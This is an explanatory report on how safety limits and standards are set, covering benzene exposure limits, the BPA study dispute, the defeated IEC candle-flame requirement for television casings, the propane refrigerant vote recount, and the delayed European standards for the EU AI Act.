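OSHA first tried to introduce the American limit in 1978, but the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1980 because the agency had not shown that exposure at the existing limit of 10 ppm posed a significant risk. When OSHA adopted the limit in 1987, it estimated that exposure to 10 ppm over a working life would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 1 ppm would cause 10. It did not set a lower limit because it considered 1 ppm the lowest level industry could feasibly achieve.

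The EU had newer research on damage to workers' blood and chromosomes, which explains part of the gap. But its scientific advisers had recommended 0.05 ppm in 2018, and the higher figure of 0.2 ppm came after governments, employers and unions considered what companies could manage. In the United States, the government's workplace safety research institute recommends 0.1 ppm. The two recommendations differ by a factor of two, and the legal limits by a factor of five.

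A common test or label cannot settle how many deaths are acceptable or how much companies should spend to prevent them, and the OECD does not try to settle these questions. According to Carregal Romero's presentation, chemical assessments "are not harmonised" because they have to fit each country's laws, and the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system does not cover the results of these assessments.

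### Who pays for the studies and which ones count

Companies pay for most of the safety studies that regulators use and usually choose the laboratory. Critics worry that a company can get a reassuring result without fraud, for example by choosing a type of animal that is not very sensitive to the chemical. GLP does little to prevent this, because it covers whether the laboratory followed its plan and recorded the results honestly, not whether the experiment was likely to find harm.

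The best-known dispute concerns bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and can linings that can mimic oestrogen. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded in a draft assessment that BPA in food packaging was safe, relying mainly on two industry-funded studies that followed GLP. In 2009 a large group of academic scientists led by John Peterson Myers objected that the agency had set aside many university studies showing effects at low doses. They also argued that one of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen.

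Industry scientists replied that many of the academic studies used few animals or only one dose, and that regulators could not inspect their raw data as they can under GLP. This is a fair point, since setting a limit requires evidence on how the effect changes with the dose. It is also practical to make companies pay for testing, since otherwise taxpayers would have to fund it or regulators would have much less data.

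The US government tried to resolve the dispute by letting university researchers examine animals from a new GLP study of BPA. The study produced better data, but scientists still disagreed about what counted as harm when the results came out in 2018. FDA scientists saw little sign of harm at low doses, while many of the academics reported effects even at the lowest dose.

How regulators weigh these studies can change a limit enormously. In 2015 EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, set the tolerable daily intake of BPA at 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. In 2023, after giving academic research much more weight, it cut that limit by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of a study of immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one. The EU has since banned BPA in most materials that touch food, while the FDA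 still allows many of these uses.

MAD did not force any of these regulators to prefer industry studies. It requires governments to accept a properly conducted guideline study as evidence, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that a regulator that accepts data does not have to use it. Regulators can also use academic research, though in practice it is harder to compare and check. In October 2025 the OECD released guidance intended to make academic research easier to use. It explains how university scientists should report their work so that regulators can judge its reliability, and encourages regulators to consider all reliable and relevant studies, including those that did not follow a Test Guideline.

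## Candle flames and television casings: a safety requirement that IEC members rejected

Manufacturers put flame retardants in plastic largely to meet fire safety standards, so the committees that write those standards affect how much of these chemicals ends up in people's homes. In 2002 American fire officials asked the IEC to require that the casings of televisions, computers and similar products resist a candle flame. TC 108, the IEC committee for the safety of electronic equipment, added such a requirement to three draft standards. IEC members rejected all three in 2008, and later versions failed too.

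Existing standards covered fires that start inside a device, for example from a faulty connection. The new requirement concerned fires that start when a flame from outside reaches the casing.

### What the test required

The fullest published version is a technical specification, IEC's *Safeguards against accidentally caused candle flame ignition* (2011). It assumes that a candle 15 centimetres tall is standing beside the device, and it covers the parts of the casing that the flame could touch. A device can comply in any of three ways:

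- Its outer surface contains no more than 300 grams of combustible material.
- The plastic within reach of the flame has a flammability rating of V-1 or better.
- The casing burns for no more than three minutes in a test with a small gas flame.

A phone could pass on weight alone, but most televisions could not.

To rate a plastic's flammability, a laboratory holds a flame to a vertical strip of it and then takes the flame away. A V-0 plastic stops burning within 10 seconds and a V-1 plastic within 30. The lowest rating, HB, only limits how fast a horizontal strip burns. Most casings were HB, according to *The Case Against Candle Resistant Electronics* (Blum and Balan, 2015). Blum and Balan are scientists at the Green Science Policy Institute, a Californian group that led the campaign against the requirement.

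The specification lets manufacturers choose how to reach V-1. They could use metal, and the 2011 edition accepts wood if it is at least 6 millimetres thick. But nearly all casings were made from two cheap plastics, ABS and high-impact polystyrene, which reach only HB without treatment. The cheapest way to raise their rating was to add a flame retardant containing bromine. Blum and Balan cite a 2008 estimate that this would cost $11 to $15 for a $300 television, compared with $18 to $23 for alternatives based on phosphorus. Flame retardants can make up a quarter of the plastic's weight, according to the Green Science Policy Institute's *Electronics*.

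TC 108's fire experts also worked on a test that would have measured the danger more directly. It capped a burning device's peak heat output at 50 kilowatts. Some products that were hard to light with a candle and stayed well below that limit might still have failed on weight, rating and burning time. A heat test could have let manufacturers sell them without extra chemicals. IEC left the test out because its results were not reproducible enough.

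### The case for the requirement

The National Association of State Fire Marshals, which represents senior American fire officials, began its campaign in 2000. It showed in tests that a burning casing could lead to flashover, the point at which a whole room catches fire. American candle consumption had risen by 350% between 1990 and 1998, and deaths in candle fires had risen by 42%.

Plastic with a better flammability rating almost certainly resists small flames. In one series of fire tests, American and Japanese televisions with V-0 casings did not spread the fire, while European sets with HB casings caught fire from even the weakest flame.

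The fire marshals had some support from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which had proposed more fire-resistant plastic for all electrical appliances, according to Fire Engineering's *More fire-resistant plastic urged for electrical appliances*. A letter from CPSC (2014) shows that the marshals had also petitioned the agency in 2004 for mandatory safety standards for candles.

Companies that make flame retardants supported the requirement, which would have greatly increased their sales. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still defends the use of these chemicals in televisions as "essential fire safety protection" in *No ignition, no fire*.

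### How often do candles set fire to televisions?

Supporters relied heavily on research by Margaret Simonson, M. de Poortere and colleagues, who concluded that European televisions caught fire much more often than American ones because of their HB casings. The European figure came from a study of Vällingby, a Stockholm suburb, in the 1990s. A single suburb is a poor basis for a Europe-wide estimate, and Blum and Balan point out that the rate there was far above those reported for England, Norway and the Netherlands. The study also counted fires that started inside the set, which are much more common than those started by candles. The researchers had a conflict of interest, because the brominated flame retardant industry funded the research and de Poortere worked for one of the producers.

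American fire statisticians found that the problem was very small. John Hall of the National Fire Protection Association estimated that candles igniting appliance casings of every kind, including those of washing machines and stoves, killed about one person a year in the mid-1990s. At a forum in March 2000, a CPSC engineer said he had reviewed 75 fire records from five years and found no incidents like those the fire marshals described. The marshals' representatives had been invited but did not attend. An electronics trade association found reports of only five injuries in 11 years, one of them serious.

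A later report from Hall's organisation estimated that candles caused 400 fires a year involving appliances. Blum and Balan multiply this by 20%, the share of consumer electronics in appliance waste, to get about 80 fires a year in electronics. This is a rough guess, because a product's share of waste is weak evidence of how often people put candles next to it.

A bigger weakness of the American numbers is that many American televisions already had V-0 casings, so flame retardants may be one reason so few caught fire. England is a better test, because untreated casings were common in Europe. Blum and Balan say that a comparison of British and American fires shows no benefit from flame retardants, but general statistics on television fires cannot isolate the effect of candles.

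In 2014 two researchers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas published a new argument for the requirement. Blum and Balan replied that the untreated televisions in their experiments gave off at most 300 kilowatts, too little to cause flashover. A television burning alone may not cause flashover, but 300 kilowatts is six times the limit that TC 108's fire experts had recommended, and a fire that size can ignite a nearby curtain or sofa.

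The supporters showed that a candle could set a casing on fire and that the fire could be serious, but not that this happened often enough to justify changing hundreds of millions of products.

### The risks from flame retardants

Manufacturers usually mix flame retardants into casings without bonding them chemically to the plastic, so the chemicals gradually escape into household dust, which people swallow. Children swallow more of this dust than adults do.

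The best-studied group, PBDEs, disrupted thyroid hormones and harmed brain development and reproduction in animals. Blum and Balan cite a review which found that the most exposed 5% of American women had PBDE levels equal to those that cause reproductive changes in laboratory animals. The chemicals also persist in the environment, and researchers have found them in polar bears.

Much of this evidence concerns pentaBDE, which manufacturers used mainly in furniture. A related chemical, decaBDE, was common in televisions, but the EU ended its use in new electronics in 2008 and American producers had phased out most uses by 2013. The candle requirement would therefore have increased the use of replacements, many of which scientists had barely tested. The lack of testing was a good reason for caution, though it did not show that the replacements were as harmful as PBDEs.

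Brominated flame retardants can also make the smoke more dangerous if the plastic does burn. They interrupt the reactions that turn carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and burning them can produce dioxins. State fire marshals wanted the requirement, but a group of firefighters and burn prevention specialists wrote that "the health risk, especially for fire fighters, is very high".

The American Chemistry Council argues that electronics are not a significant source of exposure, because flame retardants are in less than 5% of the materials in them. But that percentage does not measure how much flame retardant escapes from a large television casing into a living room.

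Estimates of the extra chemicals needed ranged from 250,000 to 790,000 tonnes a year. Both figures assume that the requirement would apply to a wide range of home electronics. A rule for televisions alone, which the IEC considered later, would have needed much less.

### How the requirement got into the drafts

Most of what is known about the lobbying comes from its opponents. The main account is a 2009 article in the trade magazine Conformity by Arlene Blum and Michael Kirschner, an electronics consultant who joined her campaign.

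After the fire marshals' proposal in 2002, the IEC set up a special group to study how likely such fires were and how preventing them would affect the environment. According to Blum and Balan, the group's 2003 report did not call candle fires a priority and did not discuss the health effects of flame retardants. The group also included few health or environmental experts. TC 108 still went ahead. A German committee record, DKE's *Accidentally Caused Candle Flame Ignition*, dates a project on the subject to April 2005, and the IEC published the first edition of its technical specification in December 2006.

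Electronics manufacturers at first opposed the requirement, and their associations said there was no evidence it was needed. Conformity says the fire marshals filmed products from well-known companies burning and reportedly threatened to use the footage in advertisements. Representatives of flame retardant producers joined TC 108's national committees in several countries and helped defeat attempts to stop the work. By late 2007 the manufacturers had given up and expected the requirement to pass.

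The fire marshals' association was not fully independent of these producers. It shared a Washington address and some staff with Sparber & Associates, a firm that lobbied for the producers. The marshals may still have been sincere about fire safety, but committee members who took them for a neutral public authority lacked important information.

IEC rules allowed the flame retardant producers to join the committees, and electronics manufacturers took part too, but nobody represented the people who would breathe or swallow the chemicals. TC 108's members were mainly experts on product safety, and few of them could judge a study of thyroid hormones in rats.

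### How outsiders organised the "no" votes

Blum, a chemist already campaigning against flame retardants in furniture, heard about the proposal in November 2007. When she asked a TC 108 voting representative about its health effects, the representative said that about thirty countries were voting on the draft and she could see it "in April after it passes". A consulting firm advised environmental groups that it was too late to influence the standard.

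Kirschner's company belonged to the American standards institute ANSI, so he could join the US committee. Blum assembled scientists to write a 46-page paper on fire statistics, toxicity and recycling. Environmental groups then found the TC 108 committee in each country, and doctors, firefighters and scientists in 30 countries petitioned these committees to consider the health effects.

Norway's committee was inclined to accept the draft because it was meant to reduce fires, according to Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group. It voted no after hearing from civil society organisations. The committee's director said their input had been crucial in reaching agreement that the standard was not justified.

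The openness that let flame retardant producers join national committees therefore also let their opponents stop them. But the opponents were lucky. Blum found out in time because she already worked on these chemicals and knew people in the field. The campaign would also have been much harder if it had faced both industries, but electronics manufacturers had their own reasons to want the requirement gone, and evidence from independent scientists made it easier for them to say so.

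### The votes from 2008 to 2015

The records of the votes are patchy, and only the first has a full count of the countries against:

| When | Text | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2008 | First draft of IEC 62368, covering audio, video, computer and communication equipment | Rejected, with 18 of 34 countries against |
| 2008 | Revisions of IEC 60065 (televisions and audio) and IEC 60950 (computers and office equipment) | Both rejected |
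| 2012 | New editions of IEC 60065 and IEC 62368-1, with a candle requirement for televisions | Eleven European countries against |
| By March 2013 | European proposal for television casings | Rejected |
| December 2014 to March 2015 | Conversion of the technical specification into a full standard | No standard followed |

The 18 votes in 2008 were about 53% of the members, roughly twice what opponents needed to block an IEC draft. The candle clause was a small part of a long document. The campaigners acknowledged in GoodElectronics' *Scientists, researchers, NGOs, DCA lead electronics industry to environmental victory* that most of the standard improved product safety. Many national committees asked TC 108 to remove the clause so that the rest could pass. Proposals to add the clause to American and Canadian national standards also failed that year.

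To keep the text without making it binding, TC 108's secretary suggested in July 2008 moving it to an informative annex, as recorded in DKE's *Secretary proposal to introduce into IEC 62368 an informative Annex Y*. But the requirement returned in the 2012 drafts. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom were among those voting no, according to the Green Science Policy Institute's *Yet another “candle” standard for TV enclosures rejected in Europe* (2012). These countries carry the most weight in CENELEC votes.

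The Green Science Policy Institute's *Another unneeded “candle” standard defeated* (2013) called the March 2013 result the sixth such defeat since 2008. It is not clear which votes this includes, though three IEC drafts in 2008, two in 2012 and one in 2013 would make six. The 2013 announcement also names the same eleven countries as the 2012 one, so it may have repeated the earlier list by mistake.

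In December 2014 the IEC and CENELEC opened a parallel vote on a draft that would have turned the specification into a standard. Other standards could then have made it compulsory by referring to it. In November 2015 an environmental coalition announced in ECOS's *Success! Harmful flame retardants a no-go* (2015) that the requirement would stay out of IEC 60065, IEC 62368 and their European versions.

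Later editions confirm this. The 2012 draft put the candle requirement in clause 11, but the main clauses of IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2014) end with clause 10, on radiation. IEC 62368-1, whose current edition dates from 2023, has since replaced both older standards. An explanatory report on that edition, IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025), covers candle flames in a one-page annex of background information.

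### What survived

The technical specification, IEC TS 62441, is still available. In October 2008, a few months after the defeats, TC 108 decided to extend it for three years, and it published the second edition in 2011. Following it is voluntary, since IEC 62368-1 does not require it.

The second edition is narrower than the original proposal. For now it should be used only for televisions, unless a risk assessment shows a problem with another product. Under it, manufacturers should also tell users to keep candles away from the device, and many television manuals contain this warning in almost the same words.

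The specification also made it easier to propose the requirement again. Its 2011 introduction said that a proposal for a full standard was the expected next step, and supporters made that proposal in 2014. They could reuse a text that the IEC had already published, while opponents had to organise again for each vote.

Flame retardants remained common in televisions after the requirement was defeated. *Toxic TV Binge* (2019), an investigation by the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, found that they were still widespread in American sets. In 2017 the CPSC voted to begin work on a ban covering electronics casings and asked manufacturers to stop using organohalogen flame retardants, the family that includes the brominated ones. The EU has banned this family in the casings and stands of electronic displays since March 2021. A company selling a television with a V-1 plastic casing in Europe would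 now have to achieve that rating without the cheapest flame retardants.

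## Flammable refrigerants: a safety limit decided by one vote

A fridge circulates a refrigerant, a fluid that absorbs heat inside the cabinet and releases it outside. Many shop fridges have used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate when they leak. Propane is an efficient replacement with almost no effect on the climate, but it burns easily. Until 2019, the IEC's safety standard for commercial fridges, IEC 60335-2-89, limited each cooling circuit to 150 grams of propane. A proposal to raise the limit to about 500 grams failed by one vote in April 2019. It passed a few weeks later, when the IEC discarded one of the votes against it.

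### Why the limit was 150 grams

Propane can burn only if a cubic metre of air contains at least 38 grams of it, a concentration known as its *lower flammability limit*. A 150-gram leak, mixed evenly with the air, could make about 4 cubic metres flammable (150 ÷ 38 ≈ 3.9), roughly the space inside a walk-in cupboard. Nearly every room with a shop fridge is bigger than that, so there was little need for a rule on room size. The IEC's air conditioner standard has a similar limit for units without special precautions, which *Enabling Ultra-low GWP Cooling and Heating* (2025) gives as four times the lower flammability limit, or 152 grams. That paper is from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which campaigns for refrigerants such as propane.

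But a single circuit with 150 grams cannot cool a large cabinet. Marek Zgliczynski, who chaired the IEC subcommittee responsible for the standard and directed research at the compressor manufacturer Embraco, told Garry (2019) that 150 grams was enough for up to 1.5 kilowatts of cooling. Manufacturers of bigger cabinets had to install several circuits, each with its own compressor, which costs more and uses more electricity. Zgliczynski expected a single circuit with 500 grams to reach 5 or 6 kilowatts, enough for a blast freezer or an ice machine.

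Governments also wanted HFCs replaced soon. In October 2016 they agreed to phase down HFCs worldwide under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. According to EIA, governments wanted new safety standards for the alternatives finished by the end of 2018. The EU planned to ban the HFCs with the greatest warming effect from plug-in commercial fridges in 2022.

Before the final vote, supporters argued in ECOS's *IEC 60335-2-89 standard* that the limit kept manufacturers from using enough refrigerant for the cooling they wanted. This was true of large machines but not of most cabinets. By 2016 one Austrian manufacturer had installed 70,000 propane units in France.

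### Making 500 grams as safe as 150

The subcommittee set up a working group in 2014. According to a presentation at the *In-session workshop on safety standards* (2016) in Vienna, its task was to define the maximum amount of flammable refrigerant and "measures to maintain the equivalent safety level as for the present limit". A higher limit therefore had to come with new precautions.

One of these is a minimum room size. Danfoss' *New charge limits for flammable refrigerants*, a guide by a Danish components manufacturer, explains the calculation. If all the propane leaked and spread evenly through the room up to a height of 2.2 metres, its concentration could be at most a quarter of the lower flammability limit. For a fridge with 494 grams, the minimum floor area is

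0.494 kg ÷ (0.25 × 0.038 kg/m³ × 2.2 m) ≈ 23.6 m²

The same leak calculation for an ordinary fridge containing 150 grams of refrigerant, in a storeroom of 5 square metres, gives a concentration of more than a third of the lower flammability limit. By this calculation, the bigger fridge in its bigger room has the larger safety margin.

The calculation assumes that the gas mixes evenly, but propane is heavier than air and sinks. The working group therefore asked for leak tests, which the German safety assessor DMT carried out. McLaughlin (2016) describes two of them, one with a kilogram of propane in a 40-square-metre room and one with 500 grams in a 20-square-metre room. Propane escaped at 10, 30 or 60 grams a minute while sensors around the room measured its concentration. The concentration stayed too low for the gas to burn except when the fans were off and the condenser, the part that releases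 the heat, was at the bottom of the cabinet. Florian Koch, who helped design the tests, called the leaks catastrophic, as if someone had hit the equipment with an axe. Koch was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that wanted a higher limit, but the tests also showed when a large leak is dangerous.

Other precautions make leaks less likely. If a system holds more than 150 grams of flammable refrigerant, the pipes connected to the compressor are allowed to vibrate only slightly, because vibration can crack them. Systems with flammable refrigerant must be sealed, with soldered joints instead of the flare connections that installers tighten with hand tools. IEC (2019) keeps the 150-gram limit for split systems, whose two halves an installer has to connect on site.

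Room size is the hardest precaution to enforce. The manufacturer has to label the fridge with the minimum room area, but the shop is responsible for following it and may later move the fridge into a small storeroom. The calculation also treats each fridge separately, on the assumption that two are very unlikely to leak at once.

### The vote and the recount

In July 2018 the draft won 75% support at the enquiry stage. The final vote closed on 12 April 2019. It had to pass both IEC tests, two thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against:

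| Votes | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 17 | 7 | 29.2% |
| Observers | 9 | 2 | 18.2% |
| First count | 26 | 9 | 25.7% |
| Count without Malaysia | 26 | 8 | 23.5% |

The draft had the support of 70.8% of the participating members, so it passed the first test. It failed the second because nine of 35 votes were negative. The participating members Israel, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States voted against it, as did the observers Serbia and Hungary. Ten countries abstained. If one of them had voted yes, the negative votes would have been exactly a quarter of 36, and the draft would have passed.

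ECOS and other supporters then asked the IEC to review Malaysia's vote against the draft. Cooling Post's *Flammable refrigerant limits approved in recount* reported that Malaysia had given no technical justification for voting no, and the rules exclude such votes from the count. Without Malaysia's vote, the share against fell to eight of 34, or 23.5%, and the draft passed.

The rule exists because a committee whose final draft fails has to reconsider it in light of the technical reasons for the negative votes, and it has nothing to fix if a country gives no reasons. Under current ISO/IEC rules, if a country sends comments that are not clearly technical, the committee must contact it within two weeks. If the committee and the country cannot agree, the organisation's technical management board takes up the matter.

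But the technical reason a country has to give does not need to be convincing. Malaysia could probably have blocked the standard with a paragraph about leaks. Zgliczynski had expected another final vote to take "years, not months". According to Battesti (2019), Malaysia appealed against the recount but did not pursue the appeal. The IEC published the new edition on 20 June.

He was also annoyed that some countries had taken no part in the enquiry vote and then opposed the final draft, when the committee could no longer change the text to meet their concerns. He did not blame the voting rules, since everyone had accepted them beforehand.

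### Safety concerns and commercial interests

Little has been published about the objectors' reasons. Zgliczynski said that people in the United States and Japan worried about flammable refrigerants in general. Ayers (2019), an American official, recorded in *UL 60335-2-89 Working Group on Flammable Refrigerants in Refrigeration Systems* that the US delegation's concerns included the higher limit for propane and the rules for ice makers, which the standard covered for the first time. He did not specify the delegation's objection to either.

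Zgliczynski replied that risk assessments had found the new rules safer than the old limit. This is plausible for a fridge that meets all of them, because the old limit did not come with the same protection against leaks. The objectors still had some reason to be cautious, since a larger leak is worse if a fan fails or the owner ignores the label.

Supporters of the draft suspected its opponents of commercial motives. ECOS's *Warming the market up for natural refrigerants* accused chemical companies of trying to undermine the draft, but it named no companies and gave no examples. The lack of detail is understandable because the IEC had refused ECOS access to the committee, but this also means that ECOS did not see the negotiations itself. Zgliczynski declined to name any group that had lobbied against the draft.

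Chemical companies had a reason to oppose it, because propane competes with the refrigerants they sell, but they also stood to gain. The draft raised the limit for mildly flammable refrigerants, many of them HFCs and related chemicals, eightfold, from 150 grams to 1.2 kilograms. The limit for propane rose a little over threefold.

There is slightly better evidence about appliance manufacturers. Koch, who thought a kilogram of propane would be safe, said some members of the working group resisted that limit because they did not build machines that would need so much. But this is one participant's opinion of his opponents, and the limit he was discussing was higher than the one in the draft. The evidence therefore does not establish that commercial rivals delayed the standard, but it does not rule this out either, because outsiders could not attend the meetings.

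### From the IEC to national rules

The new limit was voluntary until countries adopted it, and few manufacturers used it in Europe at first. ASERCOM, which represents European compressor and component manufacturers, says in *EU harmonized standard that allows 500 g of R-290 in commercial refrigeration* that companies worried about liability if they relied on a standard the EU had not recognised. They could have carried out their own risk assessment for each case, but that was more work.

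CENELEC published the European version, *EN IEC 60335-2-89:2022* (2022), in August 2022, with the limit still at about 500 grams. An accompanying amendment, CENELEC's *EN IEC 60335-2-89:2022/A11:2022* (2022), gave examples of commercial use and warned that compliance with the standard did not cover the EU's separate law on pressure equipment. The EU cited the standard in its Official Journal on 2 August 2023, which gave manufacturers a presumption of conformity with its machinery law. This was more than four years after the IEC published its text, and after the EU's planned 2022 ban on many HFCs in these fridges.

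The United States changed more of the content. In July 2019, a month after the IEC published its standard, an industry working group met in Toronto to plan a version for the United States and Canada. The group started from an older American edition and used the new IEC text as only one of several sources. UL, the American organisation that publishes the standard, approved the result in October 2021. The limit was 500 grams for open cabinets and 300 grams for those with doors, perhaps because leaked gas can build up behind a closed door.

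Federal approval took almost three more years. EPA (2024) made compliance with the UL edition a condition for using propane in new stand-alone shop fridges. Even then, state and local building codes had to allow the larger amounts of propane. At least 11 states had already updated theirs, according to *EPA Finalizes SNAP 26 Rule Raising the Max R290 Charge* (Hines, 2024).

The higher limit may change ordinary shop fridges less than its supporters hoped. Hines cites an industry estimate that 928,000 self-contained commercial cabinets in the United States already used propane or similar refrigerants. Zgliczynski himself said in 2022 that 150 grams was enough for most cabinets. He thought manufacturers might keep using several small circuits, because the new American edition also required them to keep leaked flammable gas from surrounding the cabinet. The IEC is revising its own standard again,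 and its records show that a draft of the fourth edition was ready for an enquiry vote in July 2025.

### Air conditioners

The revision of IEC 60335-2-40, which covers air conditioners and heat pumps, took longer than the one for fridges but met less resistance. Work began in 2015. Garry (2020) reported that 22 of the 24 participating members voted in favour in the 2020 enquiry vote, with only Japan and Malaysia against. Indonesia was the only observer to vote against it. The final draft passed on 29 April 2022 after six and a half years, according to EIA's *Adoption of new air-conditioning safety standard a milestone for climate-friendly cooling*.

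The standard already allowed about a kilogram of refrigerant in a very large room before the revision, according to Asbjørn Vonsild, who led the working group. The limit for a ceiling unit in a room of 20 square metres was 334 grams. The revision let manufacturers use more in a room of that size if they added precautions, such as a fan that dilutes a leak or valves that close when a sensor detects one. Cooling Post's *Standard revision a “milestone” for propane AC* compared the 334-gram limit with the new maximum of 988 grams, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The unchanged maximum may help explain why so few countries objected.

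The United States did not vote against the air conditioner draft in 2020, but its own rules stayed much stricter. UL's fourth edition, published in 2022, allows only 114 grams of propane, whatever precautions the manufacturer takes. EIA estimates that an air conditioner needs about 320 grams for every 3.5 kilowatts of cooling, so 114 grams would provide about 1.25 kilowatts, less than a typical window unit provides. EIA also calculates that the IEC limits would be high enough for 78 to 88% of the central air conditioners and heat pumps sold in the country, based on data from European models adjusted for the longer pipes in American homes.

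In April, EPA (2026) proposed new conditions for propane in home air conditioners. It asked whether to require compliance with the fourth edition of UL's standard or certification by a recognised testing laboratory. The first option would write the 114-gram limit into federal rules. EIA wants UL to relax the limit in the fifth edition, in time for the 2030 model building codes, starting with window units and systems that keep the propane outdoors.

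A European version based on the IEC's 2022 text came out in 2024. Its British edition, BSI's *BS EN IEC 60335-2-40:2024+A11:2024* (2024), replaced one from 2023. Estonia's standards body put the accompanying European amendment into effect in November 2024 and listed no EU law that the amendment supported (EVS, 2024). The IEC published its next edition in December 2024 and amended it in August 2026 (IEC, 2026).

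## The European standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity, as EU machinery law does. The most detailed safety duties in the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, concern *high-risk* systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants, helping the police or running critical infrastructure.

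Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The law states them in broad terms:

| Article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Use suitable data for training and testing, and look for biases in them |
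| 11 and 12 | Document the system and make it log events automatically |
| 13 | Give customers clear instructions, including the system's known limits |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 17 | Run a quality management system |

Engineers need more detail than these sentences give. Article 15 does not specify an appropriate error rate for software that ranks job applicants, and Article 14 does not explain how to find out whether a tired recruiter would notice a bad ranking. JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, has the job of writing standards that answer such questions.

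For most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment whether or not it follows a standard. Providers of some biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, can generally assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. If they have not, or if neither exists, an outside body must carry out the assessment.

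### How the standards fell behind

The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Parliament and governments were still negotiating the Act, so JTC 21 had to work from a text that kept changing. In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final law. The standards were due by August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk duties were to begin, and JTC 21 missed that date.

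The delay was not surprising. By February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft. The European Commission reports that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These basic questions were still open six months before the deadline.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two shortcuts. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". A draft that the national members approved at the enquiry stage would be published without a final vote.

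Skipping the vote saves months, but JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next edition. Suppose the Dutch members support a draft overall but think its test of human oversight is too weak. In the enquiry, they can vote yes and, if the draft passes, accept the weak test until the next edition, or they can vote no and help delay a standard they mostly want.

CEN-CENELEC called the decision exceptional and temporary, and every draft must still go through a public enquiry. Members can use the enquiry to reject a bad text, but it is less useful for making an acceptable text stricter.

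The quality management standard, EN 18286, was delayed less and was about to enter its enquiry when the boards met. It still had to go through a formal approval vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU also postponed the law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented a package to simplify its digital rules (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The part on AI, the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools.

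Legislators set fixed dates instead. The duties for stand-alone systems now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The second recital of the European Union's amending regulation mentions the delay in preparing standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated after the change, says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

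Fixed dates were the better choice. Under the original proposal, a slow committee could have held up a law that Parliament and governments had already passed, and companies that wanted more time would have had less reason to help JTC 21 finish. This does not mean anyone stalled on purpose. The committee had to write requirements for human oversight and bias across very different industries, many of which had little established practice to copy. But the delay still leaves people without the protection that the original timetable promised, such as someone whom hiring software unfairly rejects in early 2027.

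Providers also had a reasonable case for more time. Without standards, a small company would have had to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, and could have been fined if an authority disagreed. Larger companies can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, so applying the Act's requirements on schedule without standards might have favoured them.

### EN 18286: a standard for the organisation

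EN 18286 is the first finished standard written for the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October, almost three years and five months after the original request.

EN 18286 is a process standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, it sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, applies in every sector and mainly supports Article 17 of the AI Act. That article lists 13 things the system must cover, including procedures for design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. It also requires the provider to specify which managers and staff are responsible for what.

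A provider of hiring software, for example, has to decide who may approve a change to the ranking model and keep records of the tests done before approval. It also needs a procedure for telling the authorities if its software breaches laws against discrimination. An auditor can check all of this, which could make a difference at a company where one developer now updates the model without telling anyone.

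CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it wrote that the standard "changes everything". Like other process standards, it does not specify how well the software has to rank people. Article 17 was never meant to require that, so it would be unfair to blame JTC 21 for the omission. But the first standard to arrive therefore specifies the least about how the AI systems themselves should behave.

The legal benefit is limited too. The presumption of conformity does not help with the duties on data, human oversight and accuracy, which EN 18286 does not cover. Even the benefit for Article 17 is not entirely straightforward, because the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering only Articles 9 to 15. In practice, though, the Commission has treated Article 17 as a requirement that a harmonised standard can satisfy. It considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard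 for AI management systems, for the same purpose, but found that the standard's concept of risk differed too much from the Act's.

### Draft EN 18228: risk management without a risk level

The risk management standard should matter more for the systems themselves, because Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. JTC 21's draft, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), went to the national members for enquiry in May 2026. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to the company's business. Under the draft, risk consists of the probability of harm and its severity.

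The draft requires providers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". This wording closely follows ISO 14971, the standard for medical device risk management, from which JTC 21 also took some definitions.

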